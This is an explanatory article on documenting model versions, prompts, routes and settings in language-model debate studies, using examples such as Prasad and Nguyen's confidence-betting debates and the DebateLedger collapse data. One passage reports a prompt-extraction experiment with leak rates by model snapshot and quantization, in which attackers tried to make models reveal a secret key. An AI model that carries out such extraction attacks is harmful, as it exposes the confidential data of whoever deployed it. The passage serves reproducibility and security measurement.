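# Recording model versions, prompts and settings in debates between language models

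## Debates between language models and the data they produce

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In a debate, two or more models argue about a question, or each answer it, read one another's answers and answer again. Some researchers run debates to learn whether a person who can't check a model's answer directly could still reach the right one by watching two models attack each other's arguments (AI safety researchers call this the problem of oversight). Others use debate to get better answers out of a model, to study persuasion, or to find out which models are stronger. A single project can produce hundreds or thousands of debates, and research groups publish the text and the verdicts as data.

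How others can later use these data depends on whether the researchers stored, along with the text, which model produced each speech, what instructions it had and what settings the software used. Companies replace and withdraw their models within months, so missing details often cannot be recovered afterwards.

A debater is a language model that argues or answers in a debate. A judge is the person or model that reads the debate and gives a verdict. The protocol is the set of rules that fix the roles, the number of rounds, the order of turns, and what each participant sees. The transcript is the stored text of the debate. The run record is everything the researchers stored about how the transcript was produced, including models, prompts, settings, times and errors.

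### From motion to verdict

One motion in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) is that governments' main role in space should shift from operating there to regulating private companies. The researchers' script assigns one model to the Proposition and another to the Opposition, and reaches both through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. The requests went to OpenRouter, a reseller that gives access to models from many companies. An endpoint is the network address at which a provider or reseller serves a model.

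Each request names a model. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version without breaking the script. Others are snapshots, which the provider says refer to one fixed version. Researchers who use an open-weight model do not have to rely on the provider's word, because they can download the model's parameters, keep them and run them on their own machines.

The request also carries the prompt, the text to which the model responds. Many APIs set aside a part of it, the system prompt, for standing instructions such as the model's role and the rules it should follow throughout. And the request can carry sampling settings, which control how the software draws each next word from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature: low values favour the likeliest words and high values give unlikely ones more of a chance. (If one word is twice as likely as another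 at temperature 1, it is four times as likely at 0.5.)

In the opening round, both debaters write at the same time, without seeing each other's speeches. They are prompted to give two or three arguments, each with a core claim, a label marking its support as evidence or principle, and an explanation of how the support proves the claim. After the speech, each debater places a bet, a number from 0 to 100 for its chance of winning, and writes down its reasons, with both hidden from the opponent.

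For the rebuttal, the script puts both opening speeches into each debater's prompt. A debater sees only what the script includes, so the order in which the script adds and removes speeches is part of the protocol, even though readers can't see it in the finished transcript. The rebuttal prompt requires each debater to quote the exact claim it is attacking. In the final speech, each debater weighs the main disagreements against each other. Both later rounds end with another bet, which each debater places after seeing its own new speech but not the opponent's.

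Prasad and Nguyen used a panel of six judges, made up of two copies each of three models, and removed the bets from the transcript before the panel read it. Under the judge prompt, each judge must pick one winner without using outside knowledge and give a confidence from 0 to 100, both inside fixed tags so that a parser can extract them. The script adds up the confidence scores for each side, and the side with the higher total wins. If the judges keep to the prompt's scale, on which even a narrow victory starts at 51, a majority always wins, because four judges give at least 204 in total and two give at most 200. The confidence scores therefore affect the result only when the panel splits three to three.

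One debate has now produced six speeches, six bets with reasons, and six verdicts.

### Three forms of debate

The arrangement with two debaters and a judge comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the Alaska side says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

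Debate spares the judge from surveying every argument about Alaska and Bali. If both debaters pick their strongest available reply at each step, one line of argument stands in for the whole tree of possible ones. Irving and colleagues support this with an idealised result, which they call an analogy. With perfect play and a judge limited to polynomial-time computation, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), while the same judge checking a single proposed answer can settle only problems in NP. Whether debate works with real judges depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they say is an empirical question. In their experiment, which used images rather than language, the debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, whose accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

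*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with language models. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. Each defended one of two answers to a question about the story, over three rounds of simultaneous speeches of at most 150 words, and could show the judge quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate; for model judges the figures were 76% and 48%. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. This supports the claim about lying, but only for debates in which the judge can also see verified quotations.

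Other researchers use no judge and have several models revise their answers after reading each other's. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which copies of a model calculate the total number of gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy makes an algebra error and answers 225. Another finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. The script then gives each copy both solutions and prompts it for an updated response. The first copy now uses the figure of 140 rubies but still miscounts the emeralds, and answers 560. After one more round, it answers 595.

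The copies in this form of debate have no side to defend. The outcome is the answer most of them hold at the end, which the researchers compare with an answer key. With three copies and two rounds, Du and colleagues measured 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. The majority vote is the more useful comparison because asking a model three times can improve accuracy even without debate. On grade-school word problems, the lead over voting was smaller, 85.0% to 81.0%, and the error margins overlapped.

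Debates can also be used to rank models. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) reports a tournament in which every pair of models debated 25 topics twice, swapping sides and speaking order for the second debate. A model won a topic only by winning both debates. The swap matters because one side of a topic may be easier to argue and a judge may favour whoever speaks first. The judge was GPT-4, which also competed and came first. Repeating one model's matches with another judge changed the winner against only one opponent.

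Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, built their tournament from exam questions. One debater defends the official answer. The other is told that the official answer is wrong, and proposes and defends an alternative. A judge model that doesn't know the official answer can name a winner or ask for another round, up to five. If there is still no winner, the defender of the official answer wins. Eleven models make 55 pairs, and each pair debates 50 questions in both role assignments, for a total of 5,500 debates. Cao and Zhao intend these debates to be reused: a new model debates some of the old ones, and its results are combined with the stored debates in one ranking. The new model's rank therefore depends partly on the old transcripts, so it is important to know which models wrote them.

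Some studies combine these forms. Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among their debaters, and Prasad and Nguyen based some of their pairings on earlier results, as chess tournaments do.

### Bets on winning, and answers that change

Prasad and Nguyen wanted to know whether models adjust their confidence when they meet opposition. Between February and May 2025, they ran debates with ten models, two from each of five developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen). They produced 240 transcripts, 60 in each of four conditions. In one condition, different models faced each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself on all six motions, and the prompt included a note that the opponent was a copy. One of these three conditions added a statement that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another both sides could see the bets. Only the debates between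 different models went to the panel of judges.

The bets can be checked for overconfidence even without a verdict. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so over many debates well-calibrated bets must average 50, whichever side the judges prefer. The actual bets averaged well above 50, which means the debaters were overconfident. A single debate in which both sides bet 75 is weaker evidence than it looks, at least in the opening round, because neither debater has seen the other's speech and each can have good reason to expect to win.

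Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, studied debates in which models revise their answers, and released the data as DebateLedger. In Round 0, three copies of one model independently answer a multiple-choice question. In each of three further rounds, every copy sees all the current answers and may keep or change its own. The main part of the data contains 6,925 of these debates on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions across many subjects. A parser extracts the letter each copy chose, and the letter with the most votes is the group's answer. Ties go to the tied letter that comes first in the alphabet.

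A collapse is a debate in which the majority is right in Round 0 and wrong after Round 3. A correction is the reverse. For example, if the right answer is B and the copies start with B, B and D and end with D, D and B, the debate is a collapse. Li and colleagues give a worked example with 200 questions and the model GLM-4.6. They switched off its reasoning mode, a setting in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

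| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial majority right | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy went from 152 in 200 (76.0%) to 151 in 200 (75.5%). Going by those two figures, one would say that the discussion did almost nothing. In fact it changed the outcome on eleven questions, and the changes nearly cancelled out. In general

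final accuracy − initial accuracy = (corrections − collapses) / number of questions,

which is here (5 − 6) / 200, or half a percentage point down. The rates look different again, because collapses can happen only where the majority started out right: 6 of 152 is about 4%, and 5 of 48 is about 10%.

A record that holds only the totals does not show how many collapses and corrections occurred. A drop from 152 right answers to 151 could reflect one collapse and no corrections, or 49 collapses and 48 corrections. Distinguishing these cases requires the Round 0 and Round 3 majorities for every question, and finding when a majority broke also requires the rounds in between.

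### Re-analysis, rerun and replication

Later researchers can do three different things with a published debate study, and each makes its own demands on the record.

Re-analysis means computing results again from the stored data without calling any model, so it is possible even if the models are no longer available. For example, a reader might check the average bet in the self-debates, or count collapses under another tie rule. This requires the stored outputs from each debate and round, and the code or written rules that turned them into results. Li and colleagues store the letter that the parser extracted for each copy, so a reader can change the tie rule and recount. For a separate group of 1,255 debates they publish only aggregate results, so outsiders can't recompute the totals.

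A rerun produces new debates with the same models, prompts and settings. It requires a run record that contains the exact version of each model, the prompts word for word, the settings, and the code that decided what each debater saw. The models must also still be available. Even with a good record, the results may not match, because a model can answer the same prompt differently under the same settings (run-to-run variation), and a provider may have changed the model offered under a given name (drift). Li and colleagues warn that their own results from commercial APIs may drift in this way. If the results differ and the record lacks detail, a forgotten difference in the prompt could also be the cause, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

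Replication means testing the same claim with new debates, possibly with other models, so it can be done even when none of the original models is available. It requires an exact statement of the claim, the protocol, and the counting rules, because a change in any of these can be mistaken for a change in the models. For example, Li and colleagues break ties in their main study by choosing the letter that comes first in the alphabet, but in a follow-up on reasoning models they leave ties undecided and count them as wrong. A debate that starts with a correct majority and ends in a three-way tie is therefore always a collapse in the follow-up, but in the main study it is a collapse only if the correct letter isn't the first of the three.

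## Identifying the model that spoke

Anyone who wants to rerun a debate has to know which model to call. The researcher's script contains a name, such as "gpt-4o-mini", but the request may pass through a reseller and a hosting company, the model that answers may be a compressed copy, and instructions the researcher never wrote or a filter may affect the text that comes back. All of these can change while the script stays the same.

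### Aliases and snapshots

Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, give "gpt-4o" as an example of an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as an example of a snapshot. They found model names without a fixed version in 72 (36%) of 200 open-source programs that call language models. Their tool reported 2,472 instances, probably because programmers copy a name from one call to the next. They checked 23 instances by hand and confirmed 22. They did not estimate how many cases the tool missed, so the true share of programs may be higher.

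Providers format model names differently. Many OpenAI snapshot names end in a date, and some of Google's end in a number, as in "gemini-2.0-flash-001". A name without a date may therefore be either a snapshot or an alias. Only the provider's documentation can confirm which it is, and because providers revise their documentation, it is worth saving a copy on the day of the run.

In an early debate study, *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023) paired "ChatGPT" (the alias gpt-3.5-turbo) with "ChatGPT-0301" (the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0301). Both models answered questions from seven commonsense datasets at temperature 0, and where they disagreed they debated for up to four rounds. Before debating, their average accuracy was almost the same, at 79.21% and 79.34%. But both were right on only 77.14% of the questions, so each correctly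 answered about 2% that the other got wrong. Debate raised the pair's accuracy to 80.05%. Xiong and colleagues concluded that models lose some abilities as they gain others, and they warned against using an updated model to reproduce the results of an early version that is no longer available.

The warning is sound, but the comparison behind it may not have involved two different models. When OpenAI introduced gpt-3.5-turbo in March 2023, the alias pointed to the 0301 snapshot, and OpenAI moved it to a newer one only in late June. If the comparison was run before the move, it tested the snapshot against itself, and the 2% was run-to-run variation. The result can be evidence about updates only if the requests were sent after the move.

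Most papers in a neighbouring field don't give enough detail to identify their models precisely. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. The details were insufficient in 53 of them, and for part of the work in another nine. None of the papers discussed the problem.

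To find out whether it matters, Evertz and colleagues repeated a hate-speech experiment whose original description named only "GPT-4". They tried three models that might fit:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of hateful posts found |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.70% | 82.05% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.16% | 41.03% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.45% | 61.54% |

These models are rather distantly related (elsewhere the paper lists the second under GPT-4 Turbo), so the table shows how vague the name "GPT-4" is more than how much the behavior behind one alias can change. In a second experiment, which is closer to the case of an alias, the researchers gave a model a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to get it to reveal the key. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 4.63% of attempts and the next in 16.11%. For three snapshots of GPT-4o, the rates were all about 1% or lower. A change of snapshot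 can thus make a large difference or hardly any, and readers can't tell which from the model's name.

### What can change on the way

For each request, a script can record the model name it requested, the model name in the response, the hosting provider, the time, and the backend fingerprint, which is a code that some providers return to identify their system's configuration. Not every API returns all of these, and some changes do not alter any of them.

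| Step | What can change unseen | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | The snapshot behind the name | Returned name, if it is more specific than the requested one; otherwise the request time together with the provider's change log |
| Reseller or router | The company that runs the model | Provider name |
| Hosting | Numerical precision, software, hardware | Sometimes the backend fingerprint, often nothing |
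| Hidden system prompt | Instructions that the provider adds | Usually nothing |
| Safety filter | A refusal or shortened answer in place of a speech | Stop reason or error code, if the API returns one |
| Fallback | The model that answers | Returned name, if the provider reports the substitute |

Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and a reseller can choose among them by price or availability without the researcher noticing. It can even choose different hosts for two speeches in one debate. OpenRouter, the reseller Prasad and Nguyen used, connects users to more than 60 providers and 500 models, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). If the reseller allows it, the researcher can name one host in the request and forbid substitutes. A debate may then fail when that host is down, but this is easier to deal with than an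 unknown host taking over halfway.

The route used to reach a model can affect its output even when the developer supports both endpoints. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven commercial models, each through two routes. The models had to judge whether documents about a medical device met a requirement, and to quote evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two days. On the first day, with the same model version and settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed at least part of its output on 31 prompts through Anthropic's API but on only 2 through Amazon Bedrock. That difference is too large to be chance. The judgments themselves changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's API and none through Bedrock, which is a small enough difference to be chance. Suzuki found no difference between the routes for the other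 six models, though most of them varied so much on both that a difference would have been hard to detect.

A model's judgments can also change from one day to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same judgment on each prompt in all five runs within a day, but its judgment on one or two prompts, depending on the route, changed on the second day, although the model name stayed the same. A researcher who runs one condition of a debate experiment on Monday and the other on Tuesday could mistake such a change for an effect of the condition.

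Hosting companies can also quantize a model, which means storing its numerical parameters at lower precision, with fewer bits each. This saves memory and money but changes the output somewhat. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that hosted Llama models and found that only two disclosed optimisations that alter the output. The disclosed optimisations were quantization and semantic caching, in which the host can reuse a stored answer for a similar request.

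A provider can add its own instructions before the system prompt in a researcher's script, and can change them overnight. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received answers from a version of the Grok model with an altered system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. These incidents concerned the version inside X. Researchers who use an API may not be exposed to the same instructions, but they usually have no way to check.

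Filters and fallbacks are more troublesome for debate data than the other steps because they can depend on the content. Chauvin and colleagues list switching to lighter models at busy times and choosing a variant according to the query among the things a provider might do unannounced. Suppose a provider passes requests about hacking to a more cautious model. In a tournament with fifty motions, the substitute would then argue the two or three motions on computer security and the named model would argue the rest. The named model's score would combine both models' results, and the security motions might look unusually hard. The researcher can find these debates and set them aside if the API returns the substitute's name and the script saves it for every speech, instead of saving a single model name at the top of the data file.

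### The model table of Prasad and Nguyen

Prasad and Nguyen published more than most, including prompts, code and transcripts. They state in their reproducibility checklist that the paper and appendix list every model version. The appendix lists ten model names and gives one period, February to May 2025, for all experiments. Some of the names identify a model version much more precisely than others.

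| Name | What it settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | A numbered version | How Google ran it |
| gpt-4o-mini, o3-mini, claude-3.7-sonnet, claude-3.5-haiku | The model | The snapshot |
| deepseek-chat, qwen-max | The product line | The model |
| qwq-32b, gemma-3-27b-it, deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-14b | The published open-weight model | File revision, precision, host |

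Readers can still identify the exact models in the second group, because OpenAI and Anthropic had released only one dated snapshot of each of these four. This was luck, since the same style of name would have been ambiguous for GPT-4o, which had several snapshots.

"deepseek-chat" is the hardest case. On DeepSeek's own API, this name referred to the original DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, until late March 2025. The company then switched it to a revised version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, in the middle of the study. Prasad and Nguyen sent their requests to OpenRouter, a reseller whose names need not follow DeepSeek's, so their data do not necessarily mix the two versions. The revised version also had a separate name, "deepseek-chat-v3-0324", under which Chauvin and colleagues later monitored it, so OpenRouter may have kept the shorter name for the December version throughout. But if OpenRouter forwarded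 some requests to DeepSeek after the switch, the revised version may have answered them. The provider name and time of each request would help to identify which version answered, but the model table contains neither.

This uncertainty affects more than one row of the table. "deepseek-chat" took part in 30 of the 240 debates, including 12 of the 60 between different models and 18 against itself. It also held two of the six seats on the judging panel, so it gave 120 of the 360 verdicts.

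A change of model version could also affect a comparison between conditions. The average opening bet of "deepseek-chat" was 74.58 against other models and 54.58 against a copy of itself, one of the largest gaps in the study. If Prasad and Nguyen ran one condition before a version change and the other after it, part of the gap could come from the change. But gemini-2.0-flash-001, the only debater with a version number in its name, showed a slightly larger gap, from 65.42 to 43.25, so a gap this large evidently doesn't require a version change. The main finding, that models are overconfident, holds across many models and does not depend on which DeepSeek version took part.

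In the table that counts each model's debates, two of the open-weight names end in ":free", as in "qwen/qwq-32b:free", but the list of judges has "qwen/qwq-32b" without the suffix. On OpenRouter, the suffix selects a free endpoint, which may have a different provider from the paid one. The same model may therefore have argued on one company's machines and judged on another's, possibly at different precision.

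### Testing an endpoint from outside

Researchers have developed statistical tests for checking which model answered when the provider's word is the only other evidence. The tests treat the endpoint as a black box and compare two sets of answers.

The test of Gao and colleagues starts with a reference, for example Llama's published parameters on the researchers' own machine. They send the same prompts to the reference and to the endpoint, at temperature 1, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each. Then they compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token (a token is a word or piece of a word). From these counts they estimate a distance called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy:

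distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and an animal. The reference gives "red cat" and "red dog", and the endpoint gives "blue dog" twice. The two reference answers have the same word in one position, and the two endpoint answers have the same word in both. Between the sets, "blue dog" matches "red dog" in one position and "red cat" in none, an average of 0.5. The distance is the sum of the matches within each set minus twice the average between them, or 1 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be zero on average.

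With so few answers, the distance could easily be 2 by chance. A test for this mixes all the answers together, repeatedly divides them at random into two new sets, and computes the distance each time. If only a few of the random divisions produce a distance as large as the original, the two sources probably differ. In simulations with altered copies of known models, using 25 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text.

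In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the published parameters at two common levels of precision, and counted a difference only if the answers matched neither. Eleven endpoints differed. Perplexity's failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed all of them. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

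Fireworks' endpoint for Llama-3.1 8B passed when asked to continue Wikipedia articles, but failed with programming prompts and general instructions. Endpoint tests for a debate study should therefore use prompts that resemble debate speeches.

Chauvin and colleagues designed a cheaper test for use every hour. They send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some APIs return, along with the token, the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates, that is, the logarithms of the chances that the model gave them. These fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed, so the researchers average them over many requests. The statistic is

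S = (1/n) Σ |ā⁽¹⁾ − ā⁽²⁾|

where n is the number of tokens, and ā⁽¹⁾ and ā⁽²⁾ are a token's average log probabilities in the first and second set of requests. If one token moves from −0.1 to −0.4 and another from −2.5 to −1.6, S is (0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.6. Random reshuffling again shows how large S would be by chance.

The comparison of the methods used 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some with just one extra step of training. Each method's score measures how well it separated altered from unaltered models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The log-probability test scored 0.915, and a reimplementation of Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the first and $146 with the second.

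They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

Overall, there were 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a study that used ten endpoints for four months would encounter about three changes. This is only a rough guide, since the rate ranged from zero to 2.2 depending on the provider. No one confirmed the changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier cases. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly.

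None of this proves a model's identity. When a model's parameters are secret, outsiders have no independent reference. They can compare an endpoint with its own past, or a reseller with the developer's API, but if the developer's API has served something unexpected from the start, neither comparison will reveal it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the second comparison to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. It combines Gao and colleagues' test with LLMmap, which uses special questions to find the known model an endpoint most resembles. Both methods raised doubts about what one reseller offered as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

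Some differences are hard to detect even in the sample. Gao and colleagues' test was weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision, and in an analysis aimed at text from commercial endpoints, it could tell Llama-3.1 8B from the 70B version only 75% of the time. The log-probability test is more sensitive, but it works only where the API returns log-probabilities, as 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded did (23%). It also can't tell a change of model from a change of hardware. A test with harmless fixed prompts will not reveal a fallback that only certain topics trigger.

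Both tests need many answers to the same prompt, but a debate transcript normally contains only one answer to each, so neither test can establish afterwards which model wrote a published debate. Researchers who want this evidence have to collect it during the study, for example by sending the same test prompts before the first debate, between batches, and after the last debate.

### Open-weight models

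Researchers who run a model themselves can avoid most of this guesswork, but the model's public name is still not a full description, because developers sometimes replace the files under the same name. Microsoft did so with Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct in 2024, and the update improved its benchmark scores considerably. Microsoft published results for both versions and identified the update in the repository's history, as Evertz and colleagues note with approval. Each state of a repository has a commit ID, and a script that requests a specific ID always downloads the same revision. Researchers can also record a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character gives a different hash, so others can check that their copy is identical without relying on the website.

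The chat template is easy to overlook because it is usually a small file stored next to the parameters. A language model receives one continuous text, and the template adds the markers that show where the system prompt ends and where each turn begins. Changing the template therefore changes the model's input, even if the parameters and the debate prompt stay the same. Evertz and colleagues point out that the wrong markers can lower a model's performance, which a reader of the debate could mistake for weak argument. Chauvin and colleagues had to modify the templates of most of their models for their training experiments and published the modified versions with their code.

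The number of bits is not enough to identify a quantized model. In the secret-key experiment, Evertz and colleagues tested versions of CodeLlama 7B from Ollama and TheBloke. Without quantization, the attacks succeeded at similar rates, 18.21% and 19.39%. At 4 bits, they succeeded in 15.49% of attempts on the Ollama version and 58.16% on TheBloke's. "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" could refer to either version. The hash of the quantized file would distinguish them, as would its source and quantization method.

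The hash covers only the files, but the output also depends on the software and hardware that run them. Suzuki found that outputs changed with the graphics processor used and with the scheduling settings of the inference engine, the program that loads the parameters and generates the text. Chauvin and colleagues listed the exact versions of their software packages in a file that others can use to install them, and named the processors they used. A group that debates open-weight models on its own machines can easily do the same, but users of a commercial API rarely learn these details.

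## Recording what each debater was told

Most APIs keep no memory between requests, so at every turn the researcher's script has to send a debater everything it needs, including the motion, its side, and the speeches so far, even its own. Two debaters that run on the same model snapshot can behave very differently if the script sends them different text, and the transcript normally contains only their replies.

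### Assembling a prompt

For the Opposition's rebuttal in the debate about governments' role in space, for example, Prasad and Nguyen's script combines the motion and the debater's side with both opening speeches and a long set of instructions. The debater must choose one of four kinds of challenge for each claim it quotes and explain why winning the point matters. The instructions also describe the judge's five criteria and warn that unanswered arguments count as conceded. The debater also needs instructions for the bet, which suggest thinking of it as an amount in dollars.

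Each debater keeps the same side throughout the debate, while the speeches accumulate from turn to turn. The description of the judge's criteria is identical in all three rounds, so even in the first round it requires the debater to quote and answer every opposing argument, before the debater has seen any. If a debater makes up a claim for its opponent and then refutes it, a reader of the transcript may blame the model, but the instruction is at least as likely to be the cause.

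### Templates and messages

An appendix usually contains templates, with gaps for the text that changes. Li and colleagues' debate template has gaps for the question, the answers given so far, and the number of the copy about to reply ("Expert 2", for example). Each copy is instructed to change its answer only if it finds a genuine logical error in its own reasoning, and otherwise to defend its position.

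In a follow-up experiment, they used this template in two conditions, both starting from the same saved Round 0 answers. In one, the script filled the answer gap with all three copies' previous answers. In the other, it inserted only the copy's own previous answer, so the copies exchanged nothing. Across twelve combinations of model and question set, with 2,000 questions each, copies that saw only their own answers were 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than those that saw all three. Much of the loss came from ties, which counted as wrong. With partial credit for ties, the difference ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.4. Someone who had only the template could not tell which condition had been run.

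The prompt in the second condition also didn't fit, because it still mentioned other experts. Li and colleagues therefore tried a neutral request for self-review on two models. Accuracy was still about 2.5 points below debate, so that wording was probably not the main reason for the loss.

The published prompt may differ from what the script sent. Prasad and Nguyen describe the condition with public bets as one in which the 50% chance of winning is only implied, but the note printed in their appendix for this condition gives the chance as exactly 50%. The average opening bet in this condition was 63.5, almost the same as in the self-debates without the 50% statement (64.1) and far from the average in those with it (50.0). OpenAI's o3-mini bet exactly 50 in all twelve of its opening bets when the prompt contained the statement, but averaged 72.1 in the condition with public bets. The most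 likely explanation is a mistake in the appendix, though the statement may instead have had no effect when the models' opponents could see the bets. To find out, a reader would need the messages themselves or the code that built them.

DebateLedger has a similar puzzle. Li and colleagues say their strongest challenge to a model's answer contains a phrase about "authoritative references and expert consensus", but neither of the two versions they print includes it. The phrase may have been in the text that filled a gap.

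A script can avoid such puzzles by saving each request exactly as sent, with all placeholders filled in and with the labels that separate the system prompt from the rest.

### Turn order and visible history

In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round's speeches without seeing the other's. In an alternating debate, whoever speaks second has always read one more speech:

| Speech | Seen if simultaneous | Seen if alternating |
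|---|---|---|
| Proposition, opening | Nothing | Nothing |
| Opposition, opening | Nothing | Proposition's opening |
| Proposition, rebuttal | Both openings | Both openings |
| Opposition, rebuttal | Both openings | Both openings and Proposition's rebuttal |
| Proposition, final | First four speeches | First four speeches |
| Opposition, final | First four speeches | First five speeches |

The transcript may list the speeches in the same order whether the debate was simultaneous or alternating. If a reader mistakes a simultaneous debate for an alternating one, the Opposition will seem to have ignored the Proposition's opening, when in fact the Opposition had no chance to answer it.

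Turn order also varies in debates without sides. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared several ways of getting answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, including a debate method called ChatEval. Its debaters can answer one after another, all at once, or with a summary replacing the history after each round. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best and the median ChatEval configuration both scored 60%, so the choice seems to have mattered little there. It is still essential to record any summaries, because debaters in later rounds see them instead of the original answers.

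*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, finds that the field has settled on exchanging answers word for word and keeping only a short-term memory of the debate, by convention rather than through systematic comparison of the alternatives. There is therefore little evidence on how much these choices matter, and a later researcher can't assume that a different choice would have given the same result.

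In a long debate, the history may become too long for the model or too expensive to send, so the script has to drop the oldest speeches, shorten each one, or summarise. Suppose the Proposition's opening makes three arguments, but the script passes only the first two to the Opposition, which answers both. The judge reads the full transcript, finds the third argument unanswered, and treats it as conceded. The Opposition loses a point because of the script, and the transcript doesn't show that the speech was cut. Prasad and Nguyen tried a fourth round but could draw no firm conclusions from it, because most of their models had trouble staying coherent over the longer text.

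A report should also record whether debaters could see their own private notes from earlier rounds. Prasad and Nguyen write that in later rounds each debater had access to "all prior debate history" except the opponent's newest speech. This could mean only the speeches, or it could include the debater's own earlier bets and reasons. This affects how to interpret their finding that confidence rises, because a debater that can see its earlier bet of 70 may adjust that number instead of making a fresh estimate, as it would have to if the bet were hidden.

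The notes are worth keeping even if no debater sees them again. Because Prasad and Nguyen stored them, they could compare each bet with the reasoning behind it. When the reasoning contained a numerical estimate, the estimate did not match the bet in 9.4% of cases in debates between different models and in 20.4% of cases when bets were public.

### What a debater knows about its opponent

The self-debates show how much a sentence or two about the opponent can change a debater's opening bet. Prasad and Nguyen collected 120 opening bets in each of their four conditions. Besides the notes about an equally competent copy and the 50% chance, they tried one calling the opponent a highly skilled debater, although it was another copy.

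| Note in the prompt | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (different models) | 72.9 | 83.3 | 10.3 |
| Opponent is a copy | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Copy, with exactly a 50% chance | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| "Highly skilled debater" (really a copy) | 63.9 | 70.6 | 6.7 |

Debaters place their opening bets before they see any opposing speech, so the note about the copy most likely caused the drop from 72.9 to 64.1, and the statement of the odds most likely caused the further drop to 50.0.

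The second drop is less impressive than it looks because the prompt contains the right number, so a model can simply repeat it, as o3-mini seems to have done. The models also did not all settle on 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36.3 and GPT-4o-mini 57.1, and the overall average was 50.0 because the high and low bets cancelled out.

The smaller rise is harder to interpret. Of the 7.1 points, 5.8 came between the opening and the rebuttal. The researchers appended the note to the prompt, but the appendix doesn't specify whether they did so in every round. If the script repeated the note each time, the models moved away from the stated odds even though the prompt still included them. If the note appeared only in the opening prompt, the models may have moved away only because later prompts left it out.

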